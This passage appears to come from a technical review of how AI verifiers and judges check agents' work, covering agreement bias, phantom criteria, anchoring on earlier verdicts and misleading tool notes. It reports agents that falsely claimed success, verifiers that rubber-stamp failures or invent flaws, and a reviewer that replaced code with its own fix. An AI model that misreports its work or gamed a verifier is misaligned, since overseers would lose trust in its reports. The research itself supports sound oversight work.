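Other evidence is less direct. The engineer in *Who Approved This?* recalled that review agents read each change and ran the tests before drafting a review, but gave no count. In *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026), the reviewer had one turn and no tools, so it could not run a check. None of the 36 patches that failed the hidden tests before review passed them afterwards. This is weak evidence against reviewing without tools, because nine of the twelve tasks gave the models only the issue's title, and the model that wrote each patch decided how to respond to the review.

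A developer can get a better answer from a test with planted faults. For each fault the verifier missed, someone reads the log and notes whether the verifier ran a relevant check and whether the output showed the fault. This sorts the misses into rubber-stamping, checks that were too narrow, and results that the verifier misread or disregarded. Fifty misses are enough to show which is most common, and reading the logs takes little work compared with planting the faults.

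### The record and the result

Record evidence comes from a log and shows what happened during a run. State evidence comes from inspecting the delivered files, database or running program and shows what the run left behind. The two can disagree, so a verifier that reads only the producer's log may approve a result it would have rejected after inspecting the files.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) compared two ways of verifying an agent's work on 120 tasks in desktop applications such as spreadsheets and image editors. One was a language model that read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence and examined the screenshots from them. The other was a separate program that queried the application's files, databases and settings after the run. Both used the same checklist. The model's verdict matched that of human annotators on 95 tasks, and the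 program's on 113.

Many of the mistakes were nearly invisible in a screenshot. In one spreadsheet, the agent typed "alpha beta" into a single cell when the task required the words in two adjacent cells. The sheet looked about right, but a program that read the cells could detect the error immediately.

The score of 113 came only after bugs in the checking programs were fixed. In one case, a program looked for photo tags in the wrong database and failed an agent that had added them correctly. Wei and colleagues found such bugs by comparing the programs' verdicts with a language model's on a separate set of tasks. Fixing them raised the programs' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. Before the fixes, the programs were only about six percentage points ahead of the model that read the record.

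The comparison also changed both the evidence and the judge, so it doesn't show how well a language model would do if it inspected the state itself. Two cases from *VeriCUA*, whose model does inspect the live machine, suggest that this can work. In one, an agent asked to record one video recorded three clips and claimed success. Two other AI judges accepted the run, but the verifier found all three clips in the device's media store and rejected it. In the other, both judges rejected a successful run, but the verifier confirmed the success from the application's playback database.

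State evidence can't settle every claim. "I ran the full test suite" is a claim about the run, so only the record can confirm it. State evidence can also come from the wrong object. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported its fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version and the new one had not yet started. To avoid this mistake, a verifier has to identify which version it is checking before it tests anything else.

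### Reading code without running it

Many AI reviewers only read the code. How well this works depends on how much they have to find for themselves.

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) let models search a repository and read its tests but not run its code. The models had to decide whether two patches would produce the same test results. On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 78.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt. A second prompt made it fill in a template stating what each patch changed and tracing each test through the code. Accuracy rose to 88.8%, and the average number of steps increased from about 10 to 28.

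In one pair of Django patches, one patch passed a year to `format()`. With the ordinary prompt, the model treated this as Python's standard function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that the file had its own `format()`, which required a full date and would crash on a year.

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of equivalent pairs that the model wrongly called different fell from 22% to 7%, while the share of real differences it missed fell only from about 21% to 17%. The template therefore helped less with catching defective work than the overall accuracy suggests.

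On 200 less carefully selected patches, half of them wrong, the template raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 87% to 93%. But the model could compare each patch with a known correct one, which a verifier in ordinary use doesn't have. In its remaining errors, it assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed an outside library's behaviour from its function names, or noticed a real difference and dismissed it as irrelevant. Running the tests would have settled all these cases.

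Farrag obtained much better results on short Python and Java programs in November 2026. Six models, almost always without tools, judged whether each program met a written requirement. They accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, or 5.9% when the prompt also asked them to explain and fix any fault. The 5.9% figure would have been 20.3% under the original labels, but some of those apparent false alarms turned out to be errors in the answer key.

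The contrast with the terminal agents' 39% miss rate fits the division between search and decision. The reviewer can see both the short program and its requirement, so there is almost nothing to search for. The models may also have seen solutions during training, since the problems come from public benchmarks, some dating from 2021. A verifier might therefore judge a ten-line date-parsing function quite well just by reading it. But it has to run the code to test whether the rest of the repository still works with that function.

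## Finding out why the verdict leans towards approval

A log sometimes shows that the verifier approved work despite having evidence of a defect. It may have been unable to recognise the defect, or it may have noticed signs of it but required more evidence before rejecting the work. New instructions or a different threshold are a good remedy only in the second case.

### Agreement bias

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) measured the lean towards approval in models that read images and text. The researchers collected about 1,300 runs by agents working on websites and in desktop applications. Each verifier received the task, the screenshots and the agent's actions, and labelled the run a success, a partial success or a failure. Only "success" counted as approval. The researchers compared these labels with the results of the benchmarks' checking scripts, after repairing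 faults in the scripts for the web tasks. The repaired scripts agreed with human labels on 98% of a separate set of runs.

The verifiers approved almost every successful run, but they also approved many failed ones. In one failed run, the user had asked for the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched for it, put the first result in the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. The verifier approved the run and wrote out reasons for judging it correct.

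Andrade and colleagues call this tendency "agreement bias" and report that verifiers detected as few as 50% of failures, but some of their own results are lower. GPT-4.1 Mini rejected 40% of the failed runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected 34% overall and 26% on the web tasks. GPT-5, the best of the models, rejected 78%.

Changing the prompt did little. The researchers tried more than 28 scoring templates, with reworded labels, reordered criteria and numerical scales, and the scores stayed near the top of every scale. The models rarely chose "uncertain" when the template offered it. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 44% of failures without step-by-step reasoning and 47% with it. Taking the majority of eight verdicts gave 48%, and a long reasoning budget gave 55%. Forcing a choice between success and failure lowered the figure to 36%.

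Verifiers also leaned further towards approval when the producer was stronger. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 63% of the failures of agents built on two weaker models, but only 47% when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 28% of that stronger agent's failures. Yet the verifiers' sensitivity hardly depended on the producer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 1.17 and 1.33 with the weaker agents and 1.21 with the stronger one, while the criterion rose from about 0.3 to 0.68. The verifier may have become more lenient, or the stronger agent's runs, good and bad alike, may have shown fewer signs of trouble. We can't tell which from the two rates alone, because both explanations predict the same numbers.

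Models that judge written work can also lean towards approval. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

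A judge at those two limits would have a sensitivity of about 1.08 and a criterion of 1.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback, which gives it a sensitivity of 1.07 and a criterion of 0.45. It was much stricter than the judge at the limits, but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

### Describing success before seeing the run

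Andrade and colleagues noticed that the models often knew what a task required but failed to use that knowledge when judging a run. Their remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, has two steps:

1. The model receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually complete such a task. For the shopping task, a good description would include sorting by price and checking out.
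2. In a separate call, the model receives the whole run together with its own description, and gives a verdict.

With this method, the verifier noticed that the shopping agent had never compared prices, and rejected the run.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the description and the verdict in one response, it caught 49% of failures on the web tasks, barely more than the usual 47%. Splitting the same prompt into two calls raised this to 67%, and a dedicated prompt for the description raised it to 71%. In a single call, the model tends to describe whatever the agent did as the normal way to do the task.

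The table gives results for the web and desktop tasks together, before and after the change. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Verifier | Failed runs rejected | Successful runs rejected | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% → 51% | 4% → 10% | 1.34 → 1.31 | 1.08 → 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 4% → 8% | 1.50 → 1.79 | 1.00 → 0.51 |
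| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 6% → 12% | 1.68 → 1.88 | 0.71 → 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 14% → 15% | 1.85 → 2.16 | 0.15 → −0.05 |

GPT-4.1 Mini had the largest gain, 25 percentage points, but it also rejected twice as many successful runs. The method only made Flash-Lite stricter, while the other three also became better at telling failure from success.

To move the threshold directly, Andrade and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each web run eight times, used the share of "success" labels as a score, and set the cut-off using 605 runs with known outcomes. Failure detection rose from 41% to 68%, but false alarms rose from 8% to 23%. Sensitivity stayed at about 1.2, as expected if only the threshold had moved. By comparison, the two-step method caught 71% of failures with 16% false alarms, a sensitivity of 1.55, and needed no labelled runs.

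Some of the extra false alarms occur because the stricter verifier disagrees with a lenient script. For example, a script may pass an agent that buys the first search result if that product is the cheapest, while the verifier requires a price comparison. False alarms also did little harm when the agent could respond to them. In live web tasks, the verifier wrongly rejected successful work in 7.4% of tasks, but the agent went on to spoil the result in only 0.8%. Overall success rose from 45% to 54%, compared with 46% for the ordinary verifier. If a verifier simply blocks rejected work, the agent cannot respond to a false alarm.

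The evidence from robots is much weaker. A verifier watched a robot arm assemble a stand and hang a tool on it, and could order a new plan when the attempt went off track. The arm succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts (24%) without a verifier, 8 of 50 (16%) with an ordinary one and 16 of 50 (32%) with the two-step method.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a similar design in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Their verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, because a model that writes and applies them in one call adapts them to what the agent did. It accepted 1% to 8% of failed runs, while two earlier verifiers accepted at least 45% and at least 22%. The researchers credit the combined effect of several design choices, so the result doesn't show how much writing the criteria early contributed. They also found that models often wrote "phantom criteria", requirements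 that the task had never stated, and then penalised agents for not meeting them.

### Code reviewers that reject correct programs

Phantom criteria also appear in a study whose models leaned towards rejection. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python programs met a written requirement. On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs and accepted 2% of the buggy ones when the prompt asked only for a yes or no. When the prompt also asked it to explain and fix any fault, it rejected 73% of the correct programs and accepted none of the buggy ones. With the longer prompt, every model rejected more of the correct programs on all three benchmarks in the study.

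Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for these false alarms. Of these, 48% were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the model had added.

Farrag's study of short programs repeated this one with newer models. Among the programs that passed an audit against stronger tests, the models rejected 10.6% of the correct ones with the yes-or-no prompt and 16.0% with the longer prompt. They accepted only about 1% of the buggy ones with either prompt. False alarms were at least ten times as common as misses, the reverse of what Andrade and colleagues found.

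Many of those apparent false alarms were correct rejections. Farrag examined the 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected with the longer prompt. At least 77 were defective, 29 had ambiguous requirements, and a search of another 23 found no defects. The corrected false alarm rates given earlier, 3.7% and 5.9%, may be slightly too low, because the search for hidden defects concentrated on rejected programs. Even so, the models rejected sound work more readily than they accepted defective work.

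Being able to run code did not stop OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, from rejecting correct programs. It accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones, or 18%. It ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews. In 168 of these, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which could not show whether the original was wrong.

How far the verdict leans also varies between models. Farrag cites a benchmark of hardware designs in which twelve models rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct modules, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

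### Why the settings give opposite results

The study of agents and the original study of code review both tested Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the agent study, it leaned towards approval, accepting 58% of the failed runs and rejecting 4% of the successful ones (a criterion of about 0.98). On HumanEval, with the yes-or-no prompt, it leaned towards rejection, accepting 9% of the buggy programs and rejecting 26% of the correct ones (a criterion of about −0.36). Mislabelled programs can't account for the whole difference. Farrag found that 17 of the 164 "correct" HumanEval programs failed stronger tests, but even if Gemini had rejected all 17, it would still have rejected 17% of the others. Which way a verifier leans therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

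The tasks differ in how much a verifier has to search. On short programs, the reviewers in the replication had a sensitivity of around 4, compared with 1.3 to 1.9 for the models judging agents. A verifier with a sensitivity of around 4 misses few defects even if it leans slightly towards approval. The 1% miss rate is therefore mostly due to the reviewers' ability to tell defective programs from correct ones, and only partly due to strictness.

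The defects also differ, because a planted bug is in the code for the reviewer to find, whereas an agent often fails by skipping a step, such as sorting by price. A verifier can notice an omission only if it has its own idea of what should have happened, which probably explains why it helps to have the verifier describe success before checking.

The wording of the question also affects the verdict. In a controlled test, asking the same models to explain and fix any fault raised Farrag's false alarm rate by 5.4 percentage points on the audited programs, or 2.2 points with corrected labels. That is too small to explain the whole contrast. A bare program also comes without its producer's account of its success, and such an account can sway the verdict.

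### Proposed causes

Andrade and colleagues suspect that the lean towards approval comes from training on human ratings. Developers commonly train chat models to give answers that people rate highly, and a model may learn to treat what pleases the rater as true. This is conjecture, because they ran no experiment on training. A general tendency to please also fits poorly with Gemini 2.0 Flash rejecting a quarter of the correct programs.

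A narrower version fits both results better. A model that has learned to go along with the premise of a request might approve a run that appears finished, and find fault when someone asks it for a fix. Farrag mentions this as a possible reason why models edit correct code. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false note from a supposed expert led a judge to fail a database migration, although the judge had confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The example shows that a premise can override evidence, but not that training on human ratings is responsible. One could test this directly by giving a model the same planted faults before and after that training.

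Another proposed cause is that models take fluent or polished text as a sign of truth. Researchers have tested this in models that judge written answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises studies in which longer answers, fake references and rich formatting swayed the verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that harmless padding produced a bias of 0.547 in the small Qwen3-1.7B but only about 0.13 in stronger MiniMax models. Fluency can't fully explain agreement bias, though, because verifiers still approved too much when Andrade and colleagues withheld the text that the agents wrote. One hypothesis in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is that long accounts may even reduce approval, because more asserted steps give a verifier more to doubt.

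The third candidate is training that rewards a correct final answer even when the reasoning behind it is wrong, which does little to teach the model to spot bad reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only on final answers often call invalid proofs valid, even when the flaws are obvious. The explanation is plausible, but the paper presents it as background and does not compare models trained with and without such rewards.

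### Training verifiers to check better

Shao and colleagues did test a related problem in the training of verifiers. Experts scored mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score s′ came to the experts' score s:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. They multiplied its rating by the existing reward, along with a term for following the required format:

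R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that measured this improvement also helped set the reward, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. The training seems to have improved the verifier's reasons without making its verdicts more reliable. It offers a remedy for invented faults, but there is no sign that it corrects a lean towards approval.

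*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares the errors a verifier reports with the ones experts marked in each proof, and uses the result as a training reward. The reward therefore depends on where the verifier locates the error as well as on its verdict.

Training can also target models that judge their own work. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward to give 76% of the weight to the proof and 24% to an accurate, well-founded self-assessment, so a model could earn some reward by admitting an error.

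Luo and colleagues trained small models on checks made by a stronger model, GLM-5.2. The small model worked on a command-line task until it had a complete solution. GLM-5.2 then took over in the same environment, with instructions to check the solution, repair any defect and check again. The researchers kept only the runs that ended in success, deleted the instructions, and trained the small model to imitate GLM-5.2's part.

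First-attempt success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points across three student models. Training on complete runs by the stronger model helped less and reduced performance on a different coding benchmark by 6 to 26 points. Student models probably benefit from training on checks applied to the kinds of mistakes they make.

These gains are in task success, not defect detection. On average, the accuracy of the students' initial solutions rose by 5.5 points, and the net improvement after the initial solution grew by 7.2 points. The second figure combines finding an error with repairing it, so the training is promising for verifiers but hasn't been shown to lower their miss rate.

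### Telling a lean from an inability to see the defect

A developer can separate the two problems by testing the verifier on planted faults and their sound originals. The developer first estimates both error rates from labelled items, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does, and then calculates sensitivity and criterion from those rates.

Suppose a verifier reviews fixes to the date-reading program and rejects 40% of the faulty fixes and 4% of the sound ones. Its sensitivity is 1.50 and its criterion 1.00, so it can often tell faulty fixes from sound ones but leans heavily towards approval. With a neutral threshold, it would reject 77% of the faulty fixes and 23% of the sound ones. Another verifier rejects 10% of the faulty fixes and 4% of the sound ones. Making this verifier stricter would be a poor remedy because its sensitivity is only 0.47, and with a neutral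 threshold it would reject 59% of the faulty fixes and 41% of the sound ones.

These overall rates combine failures to find evidence with failures to judge it correctly. To separate the two, the developer should rerun the review for each fault the verifier missed, with the decisive evidence included, such as the output for 29 February, but without saying that anything is wrong. The verifier should report what the evidence shows before it gives a verdict. The developer should also include comparable evidence when rerunning reviews of the sound versions, so that its presence doesn't hint at a fault.

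| What the verifier does with the evidence | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the defect and rejects | It had not found the evidence | The checks it runs |
| Reports the defect but approves | It leans towards approval, or misunderstands the requirement | The threshold or the acceptance criteria |
| Reports the evidence wrongly or sees no defect | It can't recognise the defect | The model, or how it receives the evidence |

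For faults in the last two rows, the developer can also run a forced-choice test, showing the verifier the evidence from both versions and asking which one is defective. Because the verifier must choose one, a reluctance to reject can't affect the answer. Under the equal-width model, the expected share of correct choices is Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point. A sensitivity of 1.50 predicts 86% correct, and 0.47 predicts 63%. A verifier that usually picks the defective version but approves it when it appears alone has a threshold problem. The developer should show each pair in both orders, since order can change the answer. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

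The developer can then change the instructions and measure both rates again. Some prompts favour approval. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a maths-checking prompt with an instruction to answer "Yes" when a suspected error is ambiguous. If reversing such an instruction raises hits and false alarms but leaves sensitivity the same, only the threshold has moved. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, would be a less useful test because Cacioli found that it shifts both sensitivity and the threshold.

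Testing a verifier on faults of graded difficulty gives more information. Dong and colleagues plot how often a model answers yes against the strength of the evidence, using the curve's slope to measure sensitivity and its crossing point to measure the criterion. A developer could likewise plot a verifier's rejection rate against how clearly the evidence shows a defect. If the curve rises steeply but only once the evidence is overwhelming, the verifier can detect the defects but its threshold for rejecting is too high. If the curve stays nearly flat, the verifier has little sensitivity to defects, and changing the threshold will not help.

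## Choosing what the verifier is shown

A verifier can reach different verdicts on the same work depending on what it reads first. A developer can give it only the task and the finished work, add the producer's account of its process, or also include the opinions of earlier reviewers and automated tools. For the fix to the date-reading program, the verifier might see just the bug report and the repository. It might also see the producer's claim that it carefully tested every date format, or a note that another reviewer has already approved the change.

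A verifier that doesn't see the producer's account of its work still needs to see the producer's claims, because it can't check "all tests pass" without being given that claim. The claims can be presented as a list, without a description of how diligently the producer worked.

### Accounts of careful work

A long, confident account could plausibly lead a verifier to approve false claims. *Beyond Accuracy* tested this in September 2026 with 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of the user's criteria or violated exactly one. One user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. In the faulty version, the assistant recommended Chateau West, although one of the seven review excerpts complained of an "$80 substandard meal for two". Five models acted as verifiers and were told to check the assistant's claims against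 the reviews.

The researchers varied how much diligence the assistant claimed. In the first three versions, it gave no account, a four-step summary, or a walk through every criterion. In the fourth, it also claimed to have re-examined the criterion that the faulty choice violated.

None of these accounts hid the errors from the verifiers, which rejected 99.3% of the faulty recommendations without an account and 100% with the longest one. Of these rejections, 98% named the right criterion. But three of the five models also rejected more of the sound recommendations as the accounts got longer. From no account to the longest, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Gemma-3-27B. The rates for the two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, which could be chance. For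 all five models together, sensitivity stayed about the same (2.42 and 2.68) while the decision criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58, so the accounts mainly made the verifiers stricter.

The way the verifiers received the evidence caused some of the false alarms. The rates above come from a condition in which the excerpts did not name the restaurant they described, and about 60% of the false alarms there cited the missing names. Adding the names eliminated that complaint and cut Qwen's false alarm rate with the longest account from 96% to 65%. That was still higher than the 25% rate with the names and no account. Many of the remaining false alarms occurred because the verifier treated a criterion that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant failed.

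Qwen's stated confidence was no help in spotting these errors. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a sound choice and 94.9 when the model correctly accepted one.

Without restaurant names, adding a detailed account cut the miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised the false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. If half the work is defective, the change is worthwhile only when a miss is at least fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If a tenth is defective, a miss must be about 135 times as harmful, because there are nine sound items for every defective one.

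The contrary evidence was always on screen, so the verifiers barely had to search. The experiment therefore can't show whether an account would persuade a verifier not to open a file or run a test. It supports using shorter accounts to reduce false alarms, but gives no reason to expect fewer misses.

### Assurances that end the search

Misleading notes from a tool did more harm when the verifier had to find the evidence itself. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to audit C and C++ functions for security flaws and gave them notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. For functions that lacked a necessary safety check, the researchers sometimes replaced the true notes with a false assurance that the check was there. For functions that a developer had already repaired, they sometimes added a false warning that the check was missing.

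The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes, but 64% with false assurances. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any model. For deepseek-chat, they raised accuracy on the repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

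Deepseek-chat disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. A verifier has a reason to look for something reported missing, but seems to see no need to check when told it is present. When Liu and Gao asked the same model to check each note in a separate call, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually recognise a false assurance but often didn't check during the audit.

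Telling the model to be sceptical did not work reliably. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, which could be chance. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note did not help, even when the line contradicted the note. Having the model reach a verdict before it saw the notes and then reconsider recovered only about five points.

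The best method was to check every note in a separate call and then show the auditor which notes the code confirmed and which it contradicted. In a test planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without reducing accuracy when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

Deleting the assurances was less useful. It didn't improve detection when they were false, and it lowered detection by 10 points when they were true. So some of the original drop may have come from losing a helpful true note, not only from believing a false one. But the complete set of true notes improved overall accuracy by only about two points, so a developer who can't check a tool's notes would lose little accuracy, on average, by leaving them all out.

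### Records with gaps

A record can mislead a verifier even if it contains no deliberate falsehood. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with RFCs, the numbered documents that define many internet standards. An LLM judge had to decide whether an answer cited the document in force on a given date. It saw the titles, dates and abstracts of an older and a newer document, but the researchers had removed sentences that mentioned the replacement.

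In some conditions, the judge also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the 48 replacements from this record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 citations to these documents each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Marked as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
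|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, although it had the same two documents in both cases. Deleting a different half of the replacements gave a similar result. The statement "No replacement recorded" was true but restored few of the lost catches. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of them for every judge except Gemma.

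The warning also brought back false alarms. As a control, the test included 48 correct citations of documents that a newer document had amended but not replaced. Gemini and GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of these with the record, but with the warning they flagged six and eight respectively, the same numbers as with no record. The judges seem to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record.

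In most of the misses, the judge approved the answer and reported no problem. When Shah and colleagues added an option to report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, but no other judge used it for more than three. The option is easy to add, but a developer can't count on a model to use it.

With a complete record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but an ordinary lookup program would have caught all 48. This suggests having a program check the record while the model judges the documents without seeing it. In this test, with Gemini as the model, rejecting every citation that either one flagged would have caught 47 of the 48. Gemini caught only 25 when it read the incomplete record itself. The combined method would also have kept Gemini's six false alarms on amended documents.

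### Opinions of earlier reviewers

An earlier verdict can sway a judge even when it has nothing to do with the work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described each text as a revision and presented a random score below 4 as its earlier score. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. The effect was weakest in code review, at about 0.05 points, and roughly 0.3 for the other kinds of text.

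The researchers also used messages from a real compliance system, with labels assigned by people. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that an earlier model had misclassified. It corrected 22% of the errors when it couldn't see the earlier model's label and 11% when it could. In a second set, showing a wrong label changed 17 of 167 correct judgements to that label.

Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier results prevented the loss of accuracy on the second set of messages, but it did not reduce the shift in scores in a test on one of the texts. The researchers consider leaving out the earlier results to be the direct safeguard.

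Such cues also influence AI code auditors. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested three: the author's seniority, the framing of the task and an earlier verdict of "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". Liu and Gao report that these cues swayed all eight models in the study, mainly by shifting their criterion rather than their sensitivity.

### Senior agents and their subordinates

In larger systems, a senior agent often reads reports from several others and makes the final decision. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RI-Bench, a benchmark for this role, and tested eight models in more than 12,000 runs based on public records from peer review, the US Supreme Court and UK parliamentary inquiries. Each model received a job title and a task, either alone or with a list of the role's duties.

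The court test comes closest to checking a producer's claim. The researchers planted a false procedural fact in one lawyer's argument, such as a misstatement of what the lower court had decided, and left the correct version in the case file. The models repeated the error as fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). They may have recalled some of these cases from training instead of checking the file. Listing the duties did not change how often the models repeated the error, but the share of rulings that openly corrected it rose from 9% to 25%.

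The models were much more likely to go along with other reviewers' opinions. An agent acting as area chair read each of 118 papers submitted to ICLR, along with four reviews and the authors' reply, then made a recommendation. Another agent, acting as program chair, made the final decision from the recommendation and the same documents. Three of the reviews were generic and opposed the conference's real decision. The fourth supported it and cited specific parts of the paper.

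Without a list of duties, the program chair sided with the generic majority in 457 of 944 decisions, or 48%. The rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. With the list, which told the chair to override a recommendation that merely counted votes, the overall rate fell to 28%.

These are not error rates, because the conference's decision may have been wrong. The models disagreed with that decision 31% of the time when they saw only the paper. The generic majority added about 17 percentage points to that rate on average, but nothing for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. When the duties were listed, the models sided with the majority no more often than they disagreed with the conference after reading only the paper. In a follow-up on four of the papers, two machine learning specialists found the lone reviewer's individual points accurate more often than the majority's,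 but they mostly judged the majority's side better supported overall.

Removing every score from the reviews lowered the 48% figure by only three percentage points. Hiding the scores is therefore not enough, because the text still reveals what the reviewers think. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, the program chair also followed larger majorities more often, siding with a two-to-one majority in 28% of decisions and a four-to-one majority in 62%.

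The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of the 944 decisions, and in 891 of 939 when it had the list of duties. This suggests rubber-stamping, but both agents had the same documents and could have reached the same conclusion separately. Xie and colleagues did not test the program chair without the recommendation, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the second decision added very little to the first.

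In the parliamentary test, a model acting as committee chair summarised evidence from witnesses whose main claims came with two limitations, such as a small sample. When the model cited such a claim, it dropped both limitations 47% of the time, or 33% when the duties were listed. These figures are uncertain, because individual human readers' labels implied overall rates from 14% to 83%. The result still matters for one remedy in *Beyond Accuracy*, summarising the producer's account before the verifier sees it. The summary may remove the producer's boasting, but also its admission that it never tested 29 February.

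### Second checks by nurses and radiologists

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent double check, the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order without cues from the first. In a "primed" check, the second nurse already knows what the first found. A systematic review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, cites an observational study in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Most were primed, and these did not significantly reduce medication errors.

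This does not prove that independent checks work better. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites another systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checks work better than single ones. Most studies in that review did not define independence or measure whether the nurses checked independently.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes the primed checks there as "performative at best". Nurses lacked time and colleagues to help, and some considered a full second check unnecessary for familiar medicines. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

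Breast cancer screening offers better evidence, because two readers commonly examine each woman's mammograms and the computer can hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 screenings, in which the first readers found 616 cancers. Second readers who didn't know the first decision found another 82, but also recalled 612 more women for further tests.

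Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader had recalled her, the second reader also recalled her an estimated 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time in either case. Seeing the first decision therefore made second readers more likely to agree with a recall, but apparently did not make them more likely to agree with a decision not to recall.

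The comparison was not randomised. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader couldn't see their decisions. Hiding the decisions could not have influenced the first readers, so the screening centres probably differed in other ways. The overall cancer detection rate was about the same either way. However, in a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite, screening detected 83% of cancers when the first decision was hidden and 76% when it was visible, although hiding it also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. That study had no third reader to settle disagreements.

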